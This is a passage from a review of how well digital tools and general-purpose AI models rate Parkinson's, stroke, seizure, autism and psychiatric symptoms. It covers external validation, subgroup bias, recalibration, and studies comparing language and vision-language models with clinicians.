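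None of the groups resembles the general population. If 2% of users had Parkinson's and PARK performed as it did at home, only about 7% of its positive results would be correct. In the two outside groups, the people without Parkinson's had no other known movement disorder. But someone who tries PARK because of a shaking hand may well have essential tremor, which is a more common cause of shaking, and the study didn't test how often PARK would give people with that condition a positive result.

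Only 915 of the 1,865 participants across all the studies provided usable recordings of all three tasks. The rest skipped a task or made recordings that failed the automatic quality checks, so they got no result and aren't included in the accuracy figures.

### Accelerometer models that failed to transfer

In 2023, Schalkamp and colleagues reported that a week of ordinary wrist movement, recorded by a wearable sensor, could help identify people with Parkinson's years before their diagnosis. They trained their models on data from UK Biobank, a study of more than 500,000 British volunteers. They labelled people as "prodromal", or not yet diagnosable, if their health records showed a Parkinson's diagnosis at least two years after they wore the sensor. The models identified these people with an AUC of 0.72.

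*Wearable Movement‐Tracking for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease Detection* (Kahl, Schalkamp and colleagues, 2026) applied the same models to a German and a British group. Each included healthy people and people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who act out their dreams. Nearly 90% of people with this disorder go on to develop Parkinson's or a closely related dementia, so looking for it is one of the best available ways to find people in the prodromal phase.

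The AUC fell to 0.62 in the British group and 0.59 in the German one. In UK Biobank, the prodromal group moved less than healthy people throughout the day. In the British group this difference was significant in only four separate hours, and in the German group it was absent. The published intervals around the AUCs (0.59 to 0.65 and 0.56 to 0.62) describe only the spread across five versions of the model. The uncertainty from testing on small groups of people is probably larger.

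Kahl and colleagues think the original result was inflated because UK Biobank often records diagnoses years late. Suppose a neurologist diagnosed a man in 2012, he wore the sensor in 2014, and the diagnosis entered the database in 2017. The original study would have treated him as three years from diagnosis when he wore the sensor, although he had been diagnosed two years earlier. A model that detected his existing slowness would appear to have predicted his disease. Testing the model on other people from UK Biobank wouldn't reveal the mistake, because their diagnoses are often recorded late too.

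This explanation is plausible. It fits the British result better than differences in national habits do, because UK Biobank is also British. But other differences could have contributed. Some people with the sleep disorder will never develop Parkinson's, and others may have been much further from diagnosis than the people in UK Biobank. The researchers also couldn't calculate five of the models' 81 inputs, though these carried only about 7% of the weight. Correcting the diagnosis dates in UK Biobank and recalculating the AUC would test the explanation directly.

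If late dates are the cause, training on more UK Biobank records would not fix the models. The models might still help find people who have early Parkinson's and don't know it, but that is a different context of use and would need its own validation.

A model can also fail elsewhere because it has learned to recognise the clinic instead of the disease. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* measures this effect in the three-site walking dataset described earlier. One site recorded only patients and another only healthy controls, who were on average 13 years older. Predicting Parkinson's from the site alone gave an AUC of 0.955, higher than the 0.882 from 159 walking measurements. Within the one site that had both groups, the walking measurements gave an AUC of 0.668, and a model trained at the other two sites reached only 0.576 there.

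With 35 people at that site, both of the lower figures are compatible with guessing and with fairly good performance, so the dataset can't show whether the measurements detect Parkinson's. All three sites used the same type of walkway and protocol, so standardising these was not enough to prevent the problem.

### Computers and handedness

In *Quantifying device type and handedness biases*, Tumpa, Zawad and colleagues (2025) asked 251 people to trace lines with a mouse or trackpad and press keys on their own computers. Of these, 73 said they had Parkinson's and 26 suspected they did. The researchers counted both groups as having the disease, though no doctor confirmed the diagnoses.

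The models' F1-score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, did not differ significantly between users of Windows and Mac computers or between left- and right-handed people. But the models flagged Windows users as having Parkinson's 0.48 to 0.58 times as often as Mac users, and left-handed people 0.54 to 0.70 times as often as right-handed people. Tumpa and colleagues conclude that Windows users and left-handed people were "38–70% less likely" to receive a Parkinson's diagnosis from the models. They misread the ratio, because a ratio of 0.70 means 30% less likely, not 70%.

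More seriously, the ratio doesn't account for how many people in each group have the disease. If 60% of Mac users and 30% of Windows users had Parkinson's, a perfect model would flag Windows users half as often. The groups probably differed in a similar way here. For one of the models, the reported sensitivity, specificity and share of positive results that were correct imply that about 90% of the Mac data came from people with Parkinson's, compared with 40% of the Windows data. That difference alone would produce a ratio of about 0.44.

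The study therefore provides little evidence of bias against Windows users. If anything, the models may wrongly flag healthy Mac users more often, since specificity was 82% for Mac users and 92% for Windows users. But only 41 participants used a Mac, and few of them can have been healthy. Researchers could measure the effect of the device by having the same people take the test on both kinds of computer. They could measure the effect of handedness by comparing left- and right-handed people with the same diagnosis and similar severity.

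The position of a device doesn't always affect its accuracy. *The Reliability and Validity of the OneStep Smartphone Application for Gait Analysis* studied people in rehabilitation for a disability in one leg. Accuracy did not change significantly when the phone was on the impaired leg rather than the other one.

### Age, skin tone, body type and walking aids

Age can cause both false alarms and missed cases. In *Parkinson’s disease assessment with selfie video via feature engineering and explainable AI*, Jaratsaeng, Techasen and colleagues (2026) filmed 20 people with Parkinson's and 20 healthy people in Thailand, first with a still face and then smiling. Parkinson's makes the face less expressive, but so does ageing. The researchers say some healthy older people resembled patients, while people who had developed Parkinson's young often remained expressive. A model trained on such videos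 would tend to flag healthy older people and miss disease in younger ones, and its average accuracy could hide both errors.

Jaratsaeng and colleagues describe this effect but don't measure it, and their sample of 40 people is too small to divide by age. Their best model was right 77% of the time, but they picked it from about 180 combinations of model and settings, so the figure is probably too high. Sex could also have affected the result, because 55% of the patients were men, compared with only 25% of the healthy group.

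Body tracking is another possible source of unequal errors, since most video scores depend on it. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. They used the photographs to test widely used vision models on eight tasks, including pose estimation, the tracking step in video scoring. Across the tasks, models more often did worst for people aged 50 or over, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry.

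The pattern varied between models, though, and sometimes reversed. Models were better at finding people with darker skin than people with lighter skin in these photographs, but worse in another dataset. For one model, the difference between skin tones was no longer significant in pictures where most of the body was visible. A developer who saw only the average difference might collect more pictures of people with darker skin, even though the tracking program's main weakness was hidden limbs.

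These were everyday photographs, so they can't show how much a tracking error changes a clinical score. Clinical studies have produced little evidence on skin tone so far. *The Concurrent Validity and Test–Retest Reliability of a Smartphone-Based Markerless System* reports that participants with darker skin tended to blend into the laboratory background and that differences in body shape might affect the tracking, but it measures neither effect. Xiang and colleagues recorded height, weight and disability but did not release them with the photographs, partly to protect privacy, so other teams can't use the dataset to test for errors by body type.

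The evidence on walking aids is better. *Steps to Facilitate the Use of Clinical Gait Analysis in Stroke Patients* compares joint angles from a single smartphone video with those from a laboratory motion-capture system. The typical error was 2.6 to 5.2 degrees in patients who walked unaided and 2.8 to 6.6 degrees in those who used an aid. The researchers considered errors below 5 degrees suitable for clinical use. Only one value exceeded that limit in unaided patients, compared with 35% of values in patients using an aid.

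A stick or frame can hide part of a leg. Patients who need one probably also walk less typically, and the researchers suspect that the tracking program only partly recognises unusual movements after a stroke. Filming the same patients with and without the aid, where that is safe, would help separate these two effects.

### When "no significant difference" shows little

Many teams compare subgroups to check for unequal errors, then report that the differences were not significant. Suppose a tool detects 17 of the 20 patients in a subgroup who have the condition, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. If the tool detects 90% of patients with the condition outside the subgroup, the difference won't be significant, but the tool could still be missing a third of those in the subgroup.

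Islam and colleagues describe PARK's performance as stable across sex, age and ethnicity. But its accuracy for non-White participants was 76.3%, with an interval from 65.0% to 87.6%. Among patients with moderate disease (stage 3 on the five-stage Hoehn and Yahr scale), PARK was right 73% of the time, with an interval from 47% to 99%. These estimates are far too imprecise to show whether PARK is fair.

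NeuroSift, a program from some of the same researchers, checks whether home recordings of the three PARK tasks are good enough to use and rates each one poor, borderline or good. In *NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data* (Islam, Park and colleagues, 2026), the program misjudged 7 of 44 speech recordings from men (16%) and 13 of 57 from women (23%). The difference was not significant either, but the error rate for women could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than the rate for men to 22 points higher.

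NeuroSift made significantly more errors on speech recordings from non-White participants in two of the three ways the researchers set up the rating, and it did so once for smiles. They made 36 subgroup comparisons, of which one or two would probably be significant by chance, so the smile result may not reflect a real difference. One of the speech results (p < 0.001) remains significant after correcting for 36 tests. The researchers call the subgroup analysis preliminary and had to combine all non-White participants into one group, so it isn't clear which of them are affected.

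It is better to run a non-inferiority test in each subgroup, with the margin fixed beforehand. If a subgroup is too small, non-inferiority would then be reported as "not shown", which is hard to mistake for evidence of equal performance.

### Remedies and what they cost

**External validation** means testing the software and its cut-off, both unchanged, on people from somewhere else. It would have revealed the failure of the accelerometer models before anyone relied on them. It is still uncommon. In *Video and Wearable Sensor Technologies for Early Detection of Cerebral Palsy*, Wahle, Elias and colleagues (2026) found few examples among 48 studies of automated infant assessments.

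The new site has to recruit patients, film them and pay clinicians to rate them, and the result applies only to similar sites. The choice of people matters as much as their number. *Validity and Reliability of a Smartphone-Based Gait Assessment* tested one phone model on healthy young adults with normal walking, and states that the app needs further validation in other age groups and in people with impaired gait. A second study in healthy students at another university would count as external validation but would add little for a stroke clinic.

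A study planned to compare subgroups needs many more patients than most studies have. Researchers need about 120 people with the disease in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 70%. If 2% of the population has the disease, they would have to screen about 6,000 people per group to find that many. Recruiting at specialist clinics is much cheaper, but it brings in patients with more obvious disease, which can make the tool look more accurate than it would be in screening.

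Recruiting widely is expensive even without clinical ratings. Xiang and colleagues spent about $308,500 on collecting images and about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and a data platform. The total was roughly $74 per published photograph, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

**Local recalibration** adjusts the software's output to fit a new site. If the software scores everyone too high, as it did at St George's in the five-site study of movement scoring, the clinic can subtract the average error. With as much scatter as in that study, clinicians would need to rate about 110 patients to estimate the average error to within one point. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how patients rank, so it could not have fixed the accelerometer models. Recalibration also fits the scores to local clinicians' rating habits, which may make them harder to compare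 with another hospital's.

Tools that report a probability need a similar adjustment for prevalence. PARK gives users an estimated likelihood of Parkinson's, and estimates above 80% were fairly accurate in the study's test sessions, 55% of which came from people with the disease. A result of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The odds before the test were about 1.2 to 1, so the recording multiplied them by about 3.3. If 2% of users have Parkinson's, the same evidence raises their odds from 1 to 49 before the test to about 1 to 15 after it, a probability of about 6%. The adjustment is simple, but it requires knowing the prevalence among the people who will use the tool, and it assumes that patients and healthy people score much as they did in the study.

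**Narrowing the stated use** costs the developer little money. The makers of the stroke gait system could restrict it to patients who walk unaided, and Islam and colleagues say they designed PARK mainly for people at stages 1 and 2. But a restriction excludes people who may need the assessment most, and it protects patients only if clinics follow it. A screening website open to anyone would have to check each user's eligibility, and people without a diagnosis don't know their stage.

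A tool that **refuses to score** unfamiliar or unclear recordings can still be used for everyone else. PARK withholds a result when its prediction is too uncertain. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly switching off random parts of the neural network and checking how much the answer varies. In the 21 test sessions with the most variable answers, accuracy was 67%. Refusing to score those sessions would have raised overall accuracy from about 80% to 81%, because most of the errors were in sessions where the answers varied less. This method may also miss errors on kinds of patients absent from the model's training data, because the model can give wrong answers that vary little.

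Rejecting poor recordings may help even less. Two of the researchers reviewed PARK's 38 false positives and found at least one low-quality video in 20 of them, but poor videos were also common in the sessions PARK classified correctly. PARK was right in about 79% of sessions with three good videos and 81% of those with none, although only 15 sessions had none. Automatic checks had already removed the worst recordings. Nobody has yet tested whether adding NeuroSift would make PARK more accurate.

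A filter could also reject people because of their disease. NeuroSift treats long pauses and too few taps as signs of a bad recording, but a patient whose fingers freeze will also pause and tap less. A weak smile may mean that someone ignored the instructions or that Parkinson's has stiffened their face. NeuroSift's error rates did not differ significantly between people with and without Parkinson's, but the test sets were small, and an overall error rate doesn't show how many usable recordings from severely affected patients the filter rejected. A clinic that uses such a filter should count rejections by severity, age and ethnicity, and offer an in-person examination to anyone the software repeatedly fails to score.

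## How well general-purpose models rate patients

Developers trained most of the tools described so far on recordings that clinicians had already rated, which are scarce and expensive. General-purpose models are language models, or vision-language models that also accept images or video, trained on huge amounts of varied material and not for any particular clinical task. If such a model can apply a rating scale's written instructions, a clinic could score patients without first collecting training data. So far, these models have rated psychiatric interviews fairly well and fine movements poorly.

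### Turning a general-purpose model into a rater

Researchers have to choose the instructions, the scale's definitions, the material the model receives, and the rule that turns its answer into a number.

Instructions to the model usually need more detail than researchers expect. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores in Patients At-Risk*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to score the 24-symptom Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale. The model couldn't reliably list the symptoms from memory, so the researchers pasted in the scale's full instructions. Those left out that a score of 1 means the symptom is absent, so the researchers added that. They also required the model to give an explanation and a number for each symptom in a fixed format.

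Any model is limited by the input it receives. A transcript leaves out facial expression and tone of voice, and a video model usually receives only a sample of still frames. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Pathologic Movements?* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used two frames per second from videos of epileptic seizures. If a patient's arm jerks three times a second, most of the movement happens between frames, and better instructions to the model can't recover it.

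The rule that combines a model's answers into a final rating can add errors. Zhang and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping 30-second pieces and counted a sign as present if the model answered yes for any piece. A five-minute recording gives about 12 pieces. If the model wrongly answered yes for 5% of pieces, and the errors were independent, a recording without the sign would have a 46% chance of a false alarm. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score ten interviews three times each. It added up its own item scores incorrectly in 10 of the 30 scorings, an error that calculating the totals with ordinary code would have prevented.

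All of the above is direct prompting, in which the model receives instructions and perhaps a few rated examples. Researchers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on clinicians' ratings, or build a pipeline in which a general-purpose model does only part of the work.

*The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores interviews from depression trials on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS). Speech-recognition software transcribes each interview, and GPT-4.1 divides the transcript into ten parts, one for each symptom. The scores come from RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 1,100 rated interviews. The pipeline's main result, a correlation of 0.867 with expert reviewers, therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 rates depression.

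### Rating movement from video

The clearest failure was in rating stroke patients. In *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding*, Li, Kamalakannan and colleagues (2025) studied 51 stroke survivors and 29 healthy people. They used the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, in which an examiner scores 33 arm and hand movements from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 66. For this test, they gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, 899 videos of 28 of the participants. With one prompt, the model answered several yes-or-no questions about each movement. With the other, it described what was relevant and then gave a score.

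Both versions produced nearly the same total score for everyone, from severely impaired patients to healthy people. Giving every movement a score of 1, without using the videos, would have produced errors about as large. In one case, a patient tried to raise an arm and barely moved it, but the model's output described the task as completed.

Some of the researchers' other tests help explain this. They gave a smaller Qwen model clips in which only one hand was moving and asked whether the other hand was moving. Its answer was yes more than 60% of the time. This is a serious fault in stroke care because a stroke usually weakens one side of the body. The researchers also tested 15 models on counting patients' movements during rehabilitation exercises. The best had a counting error of 65%, slightly worse than the 63% error of a baseline that used no video. Tuning the prompts, cropping the picture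 around the hand and smoothing the output cut the error on two simple, repetitive tasks to about 20% for healthy people and patients with mild impairment, but it stayed higher for patients with more severe impairment.

The models did better at recognising what a patient was doing, such as combing hair or eating, though their accuracy depended heavily on how the descriptions were worded. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy rose from 53% to 78% after the researchers rewrote the descriptions to match the model's vocabulary, for example calling a comb a "small rectangular object". With the same wording, two larger Qwen models reached only 56% and 65%.

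The seizure study looks more encouraging at first. Three epilepsy specialists labelled 20 signs in 90 recordings of 29 patients. Zhang and colleagues compared two open general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5, with two video networks they had trained separately for each sign. The general-purpose models had higher F1-scores on 13 of the 18 visible signs.

However, the researchers counted the best result from either model, with or without cropping the face or drawing a skeleton over the limbs, and chose it on the same recordings they used to report performance. A model can also raise its F1-score by always answering yes. For facial twitching, InternVL's score of 0.548 beat the trained networks' 0.531, but it had answered yes for every recording, and only 38% showed the sign. The trained networks also weren't hard to beat. For blank staring, a program that always answered yes would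 have outscored both.

The general-purpose models' gains were more convincing on signs that last a while or involve the whole scene. The best general-purpose model scored 0.77 at identifying whether the seizure occurred during sleep, with 82% accuracy, while the better of the trained networks scored 0.73. The trained networks scored higher on blinking (0.39 against 0.25) and whole-body shaking (0.51 against 0.38), which a model would struggle to follow at two frames per second.

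*DynamicDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, on 71 short clips of neurological patients. Each model's best rate of naming the visible sign correctly was between 15.5% and 32.4%. A neurologist who saw only the clips managed 9.9%, so the task may have been unreasonably hard. Rating a movement often depends on the order of events, but shuffling the frames caused no reliable loss in diagnostic accuracy. The average loss was 5.4 percentage points, with an interval from a gain of 0.3 to a loss of 11.3, so order may still matter quite a lot.

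That test covered diagnosis, but a similar one would be useful for severity scores. Shuffling the frames of a finger-tapping video destroys the rhythm and the gradual shrinking of the taps. If a model gives the shuffled video the same score as the original, it can't be using either.

### When clinicians' ratings train part of the system

General video training can still be useful if the last step is trained on clinical labels. In *Benchmarking Video Foundation Models for Remote Parkinson's Disease Screening*, Islam, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested seven video foundation models, which are networks trained on large, general video collections. These networks turn a video into a list of numbers and don't follow written instructions. The researchers left the networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on the numbers to distinguish people with Parkinson's from people without it.

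One study used 32,847 webcam videos of 1,888 people, 727 of whom had Parkinson's. The best network for each of 16 tasks had an AUC between 0.764 and 0.853. The AUC was highest for turning the palm up and down and lowest for finger tapping, which many purpose-built systems rely on. Sensitivity was only 43% to 57%, so the classifiers missed about half the patients. A lower cut-off would find more of them but also raise more false alarms. These results don't show whether the networks can rate severity. In addition, 445 of the 727 diagnoses were self-reported.

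Fine-tuning has helped with behaviour that unfolds over many seconds. In *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 400 home videos of children. Clinicians had rated 30 behaviours in each video, such as imitation and use of language. On videos of 99 other children, the average weighted kappa between the model and clinicians rose from 0.40 to 0.56, and agreement improved on 27 of the 28 behaviours that the researchers could compare. The title's "clinician-grade" is generous, because 0.56 is below the 0.60 that the paper gives as the usual threshold for substantial agreement.

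When asked directly whether each child had autism, the model identified 16 of the 49 autistic children before fine-tuning and 31 afterwards. False positives among the 50 other children rose from 6 to 10. A separate classifier that used the fine-tuned model's 30 ratings had an accuracy of 77% and an AUC of 0.86, compared with 72% accuracy for the fine-tuned model's direct answers. The ratings may therefore be more useful than the model's own diagnosis.

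The same classifier did about as well with clinicians' ratings. The researchers found no significant difference, but with 99 children they could have missed a meaningful one. Like the cerebral palsy study by Alfano and colleagues, the test also excluded children with other developmental conditions, which probably made it easier than real screening.

### Rating psychiatric interviews

Psychiatric interviews suit language models better because patients describe many of their symptoms in words. The studies use six scales:

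| Scale | What it covers | How clinicians score it |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HAM-D) | Mood, guilt, sleep, weight and other signs of depression | 17 or 21 items, mostly 0–2 or 0–4 |
| Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale (HAM-A) | Worry, tension and bodily symptoms | 14 items, each 0–4 |
| MADRS | Symptoms of depression | 10 items, each 0–6 |
| Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS) | A wide range of symptoms, including hallucinations | 24 items, each 1–7 |
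| Clinical Global Impression–Severity (CGI-S) | Overall severity of illness | One rating, 1–7 |
| AMDP system | 100 psychiatric signs and symptoms | Absent, present or not assessable, in a simplified form |

Chang and colleagues report the highest agreement. Three psychiatric nurses wrote ten scripts with HAM-D totals from 2 to 27 and took turns acting them out. GPT-4o scored the transcripts, and the ICC between its totals and the scripted totals was 0.974, compared with 0.992 for the human raters.

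This test was easy because the scripts ranged from almost no depression to severe depression, which raises the ICC, and because errors on different items could cancel out in the total score. The human raters matched the scripts perfectly on 11 of the 21 items, while GPT-4o did so on two. GPT-4o scored weight loss as 0 for every patient, even those whose scripts included the symptom. A doctor who saw only the total score wouldn't know that GPT-4o had missed it.

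*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers. An actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three interviews. The models read the transcripts, and each clinician watched one or more of the videos. Three experts agreed on the correct rating for each AMDP item. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were each right on 72% of items, while the clinicians' average was 68%. GPT-5.1 did better than about 64% of the clinicians.

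GPT-5.1's lead over the clinicians is fragile. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 because of its results on the same three interviews, and its advantage wasn't significant on any of them after correction for multiple tests. They also combined three runs of the model by majority vote, while each clinician rated alone. When they used the clinicians' most common answer for each item, it was right on 77% of the 300 ratings, compared with 72% for GPT-5.1.

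Many of GPT-5.1's errors were cautious. Nine of the items, such as restlessness, depend on watching the patient, and GPT-5.1 marked 17 of the 27 ratings of these items as "not assessable". That is sensible when only a transcript is available, but it counts as an error if the experts could rate the item from the video. In 44 of their 69 errors, the clinicians did the opposite, rating a symptom as present or absent when the experts considered it impossible to assess.

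Because the errors differed, Lenz and colleagues simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between pairs of clinicians. For the depression interview, its choice was right 69% of the time, compared with 63% for a board-certified clinician and 42% for picking one of the pair at random. For schizophrenia, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 59% for the board-certified clinicians. No clinician worked with the model, so the simulation can't show whether clinicians would accept its good suggestions and reject its bad ones.

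Adding the AMDP definitions to the prompt raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 70% to 72% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 67% to 62%. Researchers therefore can't assume that fuller instructions will help every model.

### Good ranking with the wrong scores

In real interviews, models often rank patients well but score them too high or too low. In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 204 interviews from two studies. They prompted each model separately for each symptom, asking it to find relevant passages anywhere in the transcript, write a justification and then give a score. For depression, the model considered both how often a symptom occurred and how intense it was. The researchers left out items that require observation, such as slowed movement.

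On the HAM-D, the models' ICCs were 0.79 to 0.84 for consistency, which ignores a constant offset, and 0.74 to 0.80 for absolute agreement. Claude Sonnet's two ICCs and the size of its errors together imply an offset of almost 3 points. On the HAM-A, Gemini 3 Pro had an absolute agreement of 0.93, while Llama 4 Scout had 0.21 and was off by an average of 17 points. The models rated the same transcripts using the same general method, so a good result with one model is weak evidence that another will perform well.

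Vail and colleagues also tried longer HAM-D instructions that included experts' rules for difficult cases, such as insomnia with an obvious outside cause. With these instructions, DeepSeek R1's consistency rose from 0.79 to 0.87, but its absolute agreement stayed at 0.77. By the same calculation, its offset grew from about 1 point to 3. The abstract gives an absolute agreement of 0.877 for the longer instructions, but the results section lists that figure as DeepSeek's correlation. The best absolute agreement in the results is 0.844, from the open model GPT OSS.

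The MADRS Pipeline directly compares prompting with fine-tuning. Fodor and colleagues, who work for the trial-services company Clario, used data from 1,602 trial interviews and tested the pipeline on 251 of them. A review team scored the recordings to provide the reference ratings.

| Rater | Rank correlation with reviewers | Average error in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.867 | 3.0 points |
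| GPT-4.1, prompted directly | 0.849 | 4.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted directly | 0.848 | 4.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted directly | 0.851 | 4.1 points |

The difference in correlation is small enough to be due to chance. Fine-tuning more clearly reduced the average error, by about a quarter, probably because RoBERTa had learned how these reviewers use the scale. That would be useful in another trial with the same reviewers, but might not help with a different team.

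Fodor and colleagues also tested whether the models' scores could be used to find interviews that the original clinician had scored badly. An average test set had 30 of these among 305 interviews. Although RoBERTa's scores had a correlation of 0.867, the system using them found only about 8 of the 30 and wrongly flagged about 36 of the other 275.

### How the material and the reference affect agreement

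These studies use different statistics, so their figures don't form a league table. Even so, the type of material and the way researchers obtained the reference seem to matter at least as much as the model:

| Material | Model and release year | Reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 acted interviews | GPT-4o (2024) | Scores written into the scripts | ICC 0.97 |
| 77 clinical notes | GPT-4o (2024) | Three psychiatrists reading the same notes | Weighted kappa 0.85 |
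| 251 scripted trial interviews | GPT-4.1 (2025) | Reviewers scoring the recordings | Rank correlation 0.85 |
| 374 semi-structured interviews | o3-mini (2025) | A separate clinical assessment | Correlation 0.58 |
| 238 open interviews | o3-mini (2025) | A separate clinical assessment | Correlation 0.39 |

General-purpose models' ratings agree closely with human raters' reference ratings when the raters used much the same information as the model, but less closely when the raters knew things about the patient that aren't in the transcript.

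Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, had GPT-4o and three psychiatrists give a CGI-S score to each of 77 notes. GPT-4o's kappa with the psychiatrists' average was 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 between pairs of psychiatrists. As with movement scores, this comparison favours the software, because it was compared with an average rather than with one psychiatrist. Llama 4 reached 0.70 with the same prompt. Adding six rated examples didn't improve GPT-4o's result.

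None of these raters saw the patients, so the study shows that GPT-4o can interpret a psychiatrist's written account, but not that the account was right. In the typical note, 81% of the text had been carried over from earlier notes. If some of that text was out of date, it could have misled the psychiatrists and GPT-4o in the same way without reducing their agreement. Agreement was higher for longer notes (0.92), which probably leave less to guess, than for shorter ones (0.72).

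Chen and colleagues set a harder task, using patients at high risk of schizophrenia whom clinicians had assessed on the BPRS separately from the recorded interviews. In the semi-structured interviews, the interviewer asked about symptoms such as hallucinations and unusual beliefs. The open interviews were freer conversations, and a transcript doesn't show whether a patient has a symptom that nobody mentions. In these open interviews, o3-mini underestimated patients' BPRS totals by about 10 points on average.

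A more lenient measure, the share of symptom scores within one point of the clinician's, hid this problem. It was typically 88% for the open interviews and 84% for the semi-structured ones, so the open-interview ratings looked better even though they were worse. Most of these patients had few severe symptoms, so a rater could come within one point on many items just by scoring the symptoms as absent.

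The researchers' comparison of o3-mini with human raters doesn't show that the model is as reliable as a clinician on semi-structured interviews. They conclude that it approaches human reliability, based on an ICC of 0.73 against 0.70 in an older study of human raters. But 0.73 is the reliability of an average of two ratings. Working back from that gives about 0.57 for a single rating, and the older study didn't specify which version of the ICC it used. More encouragingly, o3-mini did about as well on semi-structured interviews in other languages, mostly Spanish and Korean, with an ICC of 0.70.

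Chen and colleagues also compared o3-mini with a simple baseline, which predicted a patient's latest BPRS total by repeating the previous one. Other teams should make the same comparison. Across 153 patients with at least two visits, the baseline's typical error was 7.2 points. o3-mini did worse than the baseline when given only the latest transcript, but its error fell to 6.3 points when it also had the previous transcript and its clinical score. Adding the previous transcript without the score didn't help, so the improvement depended on a clinician having already assessed the patient.

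### Whether newer models do better

Newer models have improved on some of these tasks. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* compares seven versions of Gemini that rated children's behaviour in home videos. Existing classifiers then used the ratings to predict autism. Accuracy rose from 72.0% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 89.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, over 15 months of releases. Part of that gain may come from model size, since Flash models are smaller than Pro models. Accuracy also depends on the videos. On Honarmand and colleagues' 99 videos, the best result with Gemini 2.5 Pro was 77%, even after fine-tuning.

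A November 2026 test of movement ratings gives less reason for optimism. In *X-AQA*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) had models judge how well people performed sports, fitness exercises, rehabilitation exercises and practical skills. The models included three recent commercial ones and a version of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, that the researchers had fine-tuned. The researchers kept some datasets, which scored rehabilitation exercises and surgical skill, out of the fine-tuning.

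| Model | Rank correlation, datasets used in fine-tuning | Rank correlation, rehabilitation and surgical datasets kept out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B | 0.61 | 0.24 |

After fine-tuning, Qwen did best on new recordings from the datasets it was tuned on, but it lost most of that advantage on other datasets. The commercial models were not fine-tuned on any of these datasets, and their rankings were weak on the rehabilitation and surgical videos too. Ding and colleagues pooled the two kinds of video, so their figures don't show how well any model ranked the rehabilitation patients alone.

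Interview studies lag further behind the technology. The newest models in those described here date from late 2025, and neither the interview nor the movement studies include the strongest models available in December 2026. Privacy is one reason for the delay in studies that use patient videos. Islam and colleagues used only open models they could run on their own computers, to avoid sending patients' videos to another company. Hospitals that can use a commercial model securely could repeat the stroke test with the same videos and prompts. If the scores still barely differed between severely impaired and healthy people, a larger validation study would have little point.

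## Applying the same standards to general-purpose models

The developer of a finger-tapping program fixes most of its design before anyone validates it. With a general-purpose model, the hospital or company that wants a rater has to choose the model version, the instructions, the answer format, the rule that turns answers into a score, and the software that runs the model. A result for "GPT-5" or "Claude" in general is therefore weak evidence about a particular clinic's tool. Validation has to test the complete rater, with all of these choices fixed, for one stated use.

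The best evidence for this is Lin's October 2026 study of depression ratings, which compared hundreds of such raters on the same interviews.

### How Lin built 880 raters

An animated interviewer, controlled by a person in another room, questioned 189 adults who had already filled in the PHQ-8. This questionnaire asks how often eight symptoms of depression have bothered the respondent over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and the usual threshold for possible depression is a total of 10. About 30% of the participants scored 10 or more.

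Lin had 11 open models estimate each participant's questionnaire answers from the transcript. Lin worded the instructions five ways, telling the model to complete the questionnaire on the participant's behalf, rate as an experienced psychiatrist, count only symptoms the participant explicitly reported, answer as if it were the participant, or use indirect cues such as avoidance. The models received either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation, and they answered in digits, letters, or the same letters with their meanings reversed.

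Lin scored the answers in two ways, either taking the most likely rating for each symptom or averaging the possible ratings by probability. If a model gives a 60% probability to 0 and 40% to 1 for each of the eight symptoms, the first method gives a total of 0 and the second gives 8 × 0.4, or 3.2. Lin also asked for a single overall total instead of eight ratings. All the combinations together make 880 raters.

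Lin preregistered the study and locked the analysis code before comparing any scores with the questionnaires. Lin then ran the locked procedure once on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory, which were conducted by a fully automated interviewer and transcribed automatically.

### How much of the score comes from the rater

To find out why scores differed, Lin used generalizability analysis, which divides the variance among its possible sources. An invented example with two raters and two patients shows the idea:

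| | Patient A | Patient B | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Rater 2 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| Patient's average | 8 | 12 | |

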